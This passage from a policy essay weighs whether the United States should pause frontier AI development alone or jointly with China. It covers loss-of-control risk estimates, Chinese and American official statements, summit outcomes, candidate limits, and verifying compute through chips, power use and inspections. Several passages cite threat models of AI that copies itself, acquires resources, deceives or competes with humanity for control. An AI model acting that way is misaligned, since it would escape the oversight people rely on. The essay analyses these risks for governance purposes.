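People disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. In January, Amodei rejected the view that AI trained to pursue many different goals will inevitably seek power. He wrote that this view rests on the assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas real models have a wide range of humanlike motives. He still considered misalignment a real risk, because AI is unpredictable and hard to control. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043, though they did not necessarily expect people to lose control of it.

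Someone who is unsure how likely we are to lose control of AI should still count the risk, using the average of their estimates. If they think the chance is equally likely to be 2 percent or 30 percent, they should use 16 percent. In the earlier calculation, a pause that raised China's chance of finishing first to 30 percent would then be better than going on if coming second was less than a third as bad as losing control. If the chance of losing control was only 2 percent, coming second would have to be less than 4 percent as bad.

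Some defenders of American leadership accept that a large enough risk from AI would outweigh the danger of being overtaken. Prasad and Welch want the United States to increase its lead unless concerns about existential safety become "overwhelming". Amodei wrote in January that much stronger action would require better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September, he was warning that misaligned agents might soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express, and he called for a slowdown.

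None of them gives the level of risk that would justify a pause. Under the assumptions above, someone who thinks Chinese domination would be half as bad as losing control should accept a pause that doubles China's chance of finishing first, from 10 to 20 percent, if the risk of losing control exceeds about 11 percent. If the pause would triple China's chance to 30 percent, the risk would have to exceed about 22 percent.

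## Whether the United States and China could slow down together

Most of the argument against a unilateral pause does not apply to a mutual one, because neither country can overtake the other while both have stopped. Only premise 5, the claim that no mutual pause is available, still applies.

A joint slowdown would require both governments to see a danger worth stopping for and agree on a limit. Each would also need a way to check whether the other was complying, and a response if it wasn't.

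### What the Chinese government fears

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "we should ensure that AI is always under human control". He then urged countries to oppose overstretching the idea of national security in AI, which a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint (2026) interprets as a jab at American chip controls. In the same speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, explains that steadiness without speed is stagnation and speed without steadiness is recklessness. That position is compatible with many safety rules but hard to reconcile with a pause.

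China's internet regulator has been more specific about the danger. In its 2025 safety framework, it warned that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In the 2026 update, published on September 14, it added that AI is increasingly able to act on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has different priorities. In an article published the day before that update, Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours cheaply, find weaknesses in Chinese computer systems and collect state secrets, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen wants an early-warning platform and specific AI laws, but also faster work on chips and software. He calls innovation the "primary driving force"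 and security the "baseline requirement", as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded that Beijing sees AI safety as a matter of rivalry and won't trade political security for an international agreement, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). Gao's conclusion may be too strong, since a spy chief like Chen would stress foreign threats whatever the rest of the government thought. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that Chen didn't mention the American companies' calls to slow down.

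Two days after Amodei published his plan, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called American talk of slowing AI "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. The reaction is understandable, because Amodei wants the US to tighten chip controls on China while seeking an agreement with it. The controls would hurt China before it knew what it would get in return.

On November 16, Qiushi published a much starker warning that AI could, in an "intelligence explosion", develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article may express only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

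Still, it differs greatly from what Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote in a sister journal in June, in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*. Yang called AI a tool of production with no consciousness, and treated panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding. An official who believes that has little reason to negotiate about loss of control.

Some Chinese scientists want to go slower. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down a little and get safety right than to lead humanity into an irreversible disaster. China Daily ran an English version in February under the title *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026). Publication in state newspapers matters, though it doesn't make his view policy. Zhang Hongshi's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), published in People's Daily on December 1, called for countries to work together on risk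 assessment, safety tests and emergency response, provided that this protects China's security and development interests.

Both countries have people in authority who take loss of control seriously, but neither government considers it urgent enough to stop AI development. They agree more readily about misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Chinese and Western scientists who met in London in April warned that groups with limited technical skills might have some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). That fear could support joint security work, but governments can address much of the risk without limiting how capable their own companies' models become.

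### Is the race mainly American?

Some critics think the United States is racing more or less alone. Alvin Wang Graylin, a former technology executive, calls the idea that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. A guest on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* contrasts China's approach with an American focus on building something close to superintelligence.

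China's national strategy fits this view. Its "AI Plus" plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and none of these six areas is a project to build superintelligence. Chinese engineers told the Wall Street Journal that they trail American laboratories by months or more, and some of them see an AI apocalypse as a first-world problem.

But several Chinese companies now have larger ambitions. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, reports that Tang and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, have both begun discussing AGI, safety tests and responsible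 deployment in public. Tang has also promised to spend billions of dollars on safety, including research into how AI makes decisions.

The Chinese government is competing at the frontier too. When Anthropic released Mythos, the government pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.ai said it had done so. The claim that the race is mainly American was therefore more accurate a year or two ago, though it still describes the Chinese government's plans better than Chinese companies' plans.

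If Beijing doesn't much want superintelligence, it would give up little by accepting a limit on it, which should make agreement easier. But a Chinese company that stays a few months behind the American ones will get close to whatever they build, whether or not it set out to. China's different priorities are a reason to expect that it would slow down if the US did, but they don't show that it would stop.

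### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks "produced nothing", according to a column in Townhall (2026). In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The Wire China reported that the agenda covered unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. None of these topics concerns how fast companies develop AI. The leaders agreed to further talks, and their officials held a first dialogue in September, just before Xi visited Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider trade talks as candid and constructive.

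The two governments agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and planned another AI dialogue for November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes". He also said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and put the American lead at a year or more, well above the seven months that most measurements suggest.

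Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously.

China's own record is much shorter. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the foreign ministry's account doesn't mention any limits on military systems. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work in practice.

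Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns* that none of Biden's three in-person summits with Xi produced a joint communiqué, because the two sides find them too difficult to negotiate. A short record of a summit therefore doesn't prove that the leaders disagreed. But a pause would need a far more detailed text than a communiqué.

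On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, although he thought AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. A government that won't regulate its own companies can't promise another country that those companies will stop. The administration has since gone a little further at home. On December 3, its officials met six companies that had signed an AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such auditors could one day supply evidence for a treaty, but China is not part of the accord.

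In November, the US imposed new limits on China's access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the limits violated understandings between the two countries' leaders and warned of countermeasures, but it extended its pause on export curbs for several minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Florida in December.

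Before the Beijing summit, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) thought that a bargain with major concessions would probably require both sides to give up too much, partly because Beijing expects Washington to return to competition eventually. The chip limits have probably not changed that expectation.

### Where to draw the limit

"Stop together" can mean several things, and which country benefits depends on the meaning. With an American lead of seven months, three possible limits would work out as follows.

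| Limit | Effect on the American lead | Who has more reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze: each country stops at its own best model | Stays at seven months | China |
| Common ceiling: nobody goes beyond the best existing model | Gone after about seven months | United States |
| Half pace: both countries develop AI half as fast | Stays at seven months of normal progress, which would take China 14 months to make up | China |

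A freeze also gives the United States a margin for error by preserving its lead. If China secretly resumed at full pace and the US took four months to notice, the US would still be three months ahead. If both countries had instead stopped at a common ceiling, the same delay would put China four months ahead. The less the US trusts its inspectors, the more it should want a freeze, but a freeze is also the agreement China has the least reason to sign.

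The US could offer China something in return, such as access to chips, but more chips would make it easier for China to cheat. NCAFP reports that Beijing has been ambivalent even about buying Nvidia's H200 chips, partly because it worries they would create new national security vulnerabilities.

Negotiators would also have to define the limit by something they can measure. On December 1, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds that a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Jiqizhixin's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線*. Before crossing the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor the model effectively.

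Perplexity has the advantage of improving steadily, whereas new models quickly get full marks on many other tests. But it mainly tracks the first stage of training, so it can miss abilities that a model gains later. Scores are also comparable only if everybody uses the same text, and a company could cheat by submitting a weaker model for testing. OpenAI hasn't said where the thresholds should be or who would enforce them.

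### Checking chips, buildings and power

Training a frontier model is easier to detect than most secret weapons research because it takes so many specialised chips. An Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, enough to power a small city, and would fill a building that satellites can easily see. A cluster of 10,000 would need only 14 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site might use.

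But a smaller cluster is also slower. A training run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take 30 months on 10,000. If inspectors, spies and whistleblowers together had a 5 percent chance of discovering the project each month, they would catch the three-month run 14 percent of the time and the 30-month run 79 percent of the time.

Better training methods would weaken this protection. If they cut the computing power needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a cluster a tenth of the size could train the same model in the same time about two years later. A treaty that limited computing power would have to lower the limit regularly or also limit research on training methods, which would be far harder to check.

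| What to check | What is possible now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records from a few large manufacturers | A full count of smuggled and Chinese-made chips, and location checks that are hard to fake |
| Data centres | Satellite images of large sites | A way to find small sites and prove what their chips are doing |
| Energy use | Metering at known sites | A reliable way to tell training from serving customers |
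| Companies | Auditors whom the company or its government admits | Access for a rival's inspectors that doesn't expose secrets |

The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027, nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. Host countries could help inspect the rented centres. The smuggled chips would be harder to find, but training a model on them alone would take about 14 times as long as training it on all of China's advanced computing power.

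China would need to inspect the United States more closely than the United States would need to inspect China. If the US has 16 times as much computing power as China, as 80,000 Hours estimates, hiding just 7 percent of it would conceal more than China's entire supply. American companies would have to let Chinese inspectors, or neutral ones whom China trusted, see most of what their chips were doing. Trump's remark about not opening up when you're leading suggests that these inspectors would be unwelcome.

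Imperfect inspections could still be enough to deter cheating. In the RAND prisoner's dilemma, with the earlier numbers, each country gets 6 if both hold back, 7 if it alone accelerates and 5 if both accelerate. If a country that detects cheating in time responds by accelerating too, the cheater gets 5. A country then expects to gain from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 50 percent. In a trust dilemma, inspections would mainly reassure each side that the other was holding back.

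If one country cheated, the obvious response would be for the other to speed up again, which its companies could do quickly if they had kept their chips and staff. That would bring back the danger the pause was meant to prevent, so governments would need smaller penalties, such as cutting off chip sales, for smaller breaches. They would also have to tell cheating from mistakes, and the incident channel agreed in Washington might help with that.

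### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows what good inspections can achieve. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. They exchanged lists of missiles and bases and inspected each other's sites. American inspectors at the gate of the Soviet factory at Votkinsk could X-ray what left it, because the factory still made a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like part of a banned one. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the US withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

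The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. The convention lets a country take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

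Large data centres, like missile factories, are few and hard to hide. But a data centre can train a new model or serve customers with an old one, just as a laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. To tell which it is doing, inspectors would need an equivalent of the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, perhaps chips that keep tamper-proof records of their work. Nobody has such a system ready for a treaty between rivals.

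Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn against any reliance on nuclear comparisons. They argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its nature and in how it affects the world, and that treating the US and China as a new Cold War pair ignores everyone else. Leaving others out is a practical problem for a pause, because a company might move its training to a third country. A treaty would have to cover the countries that host large data centres, though few of them could build a frontier model without American or Chinese help.

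Time is another difficulty. The missile treaty took six years to negotiate. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations says that AI's hacking abilities are doubling every four months, and at that rate they would double 18 times in six years. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, proposes slowing down now, until companies and governments have the security and governance to slow down sharply later (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The US and China could also start building inspection tools together before agreeing on a limit, since both would need the tools whatever the limit.

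Cold War precedents may not reassure China, even where they worked. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American visitor recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the US and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."
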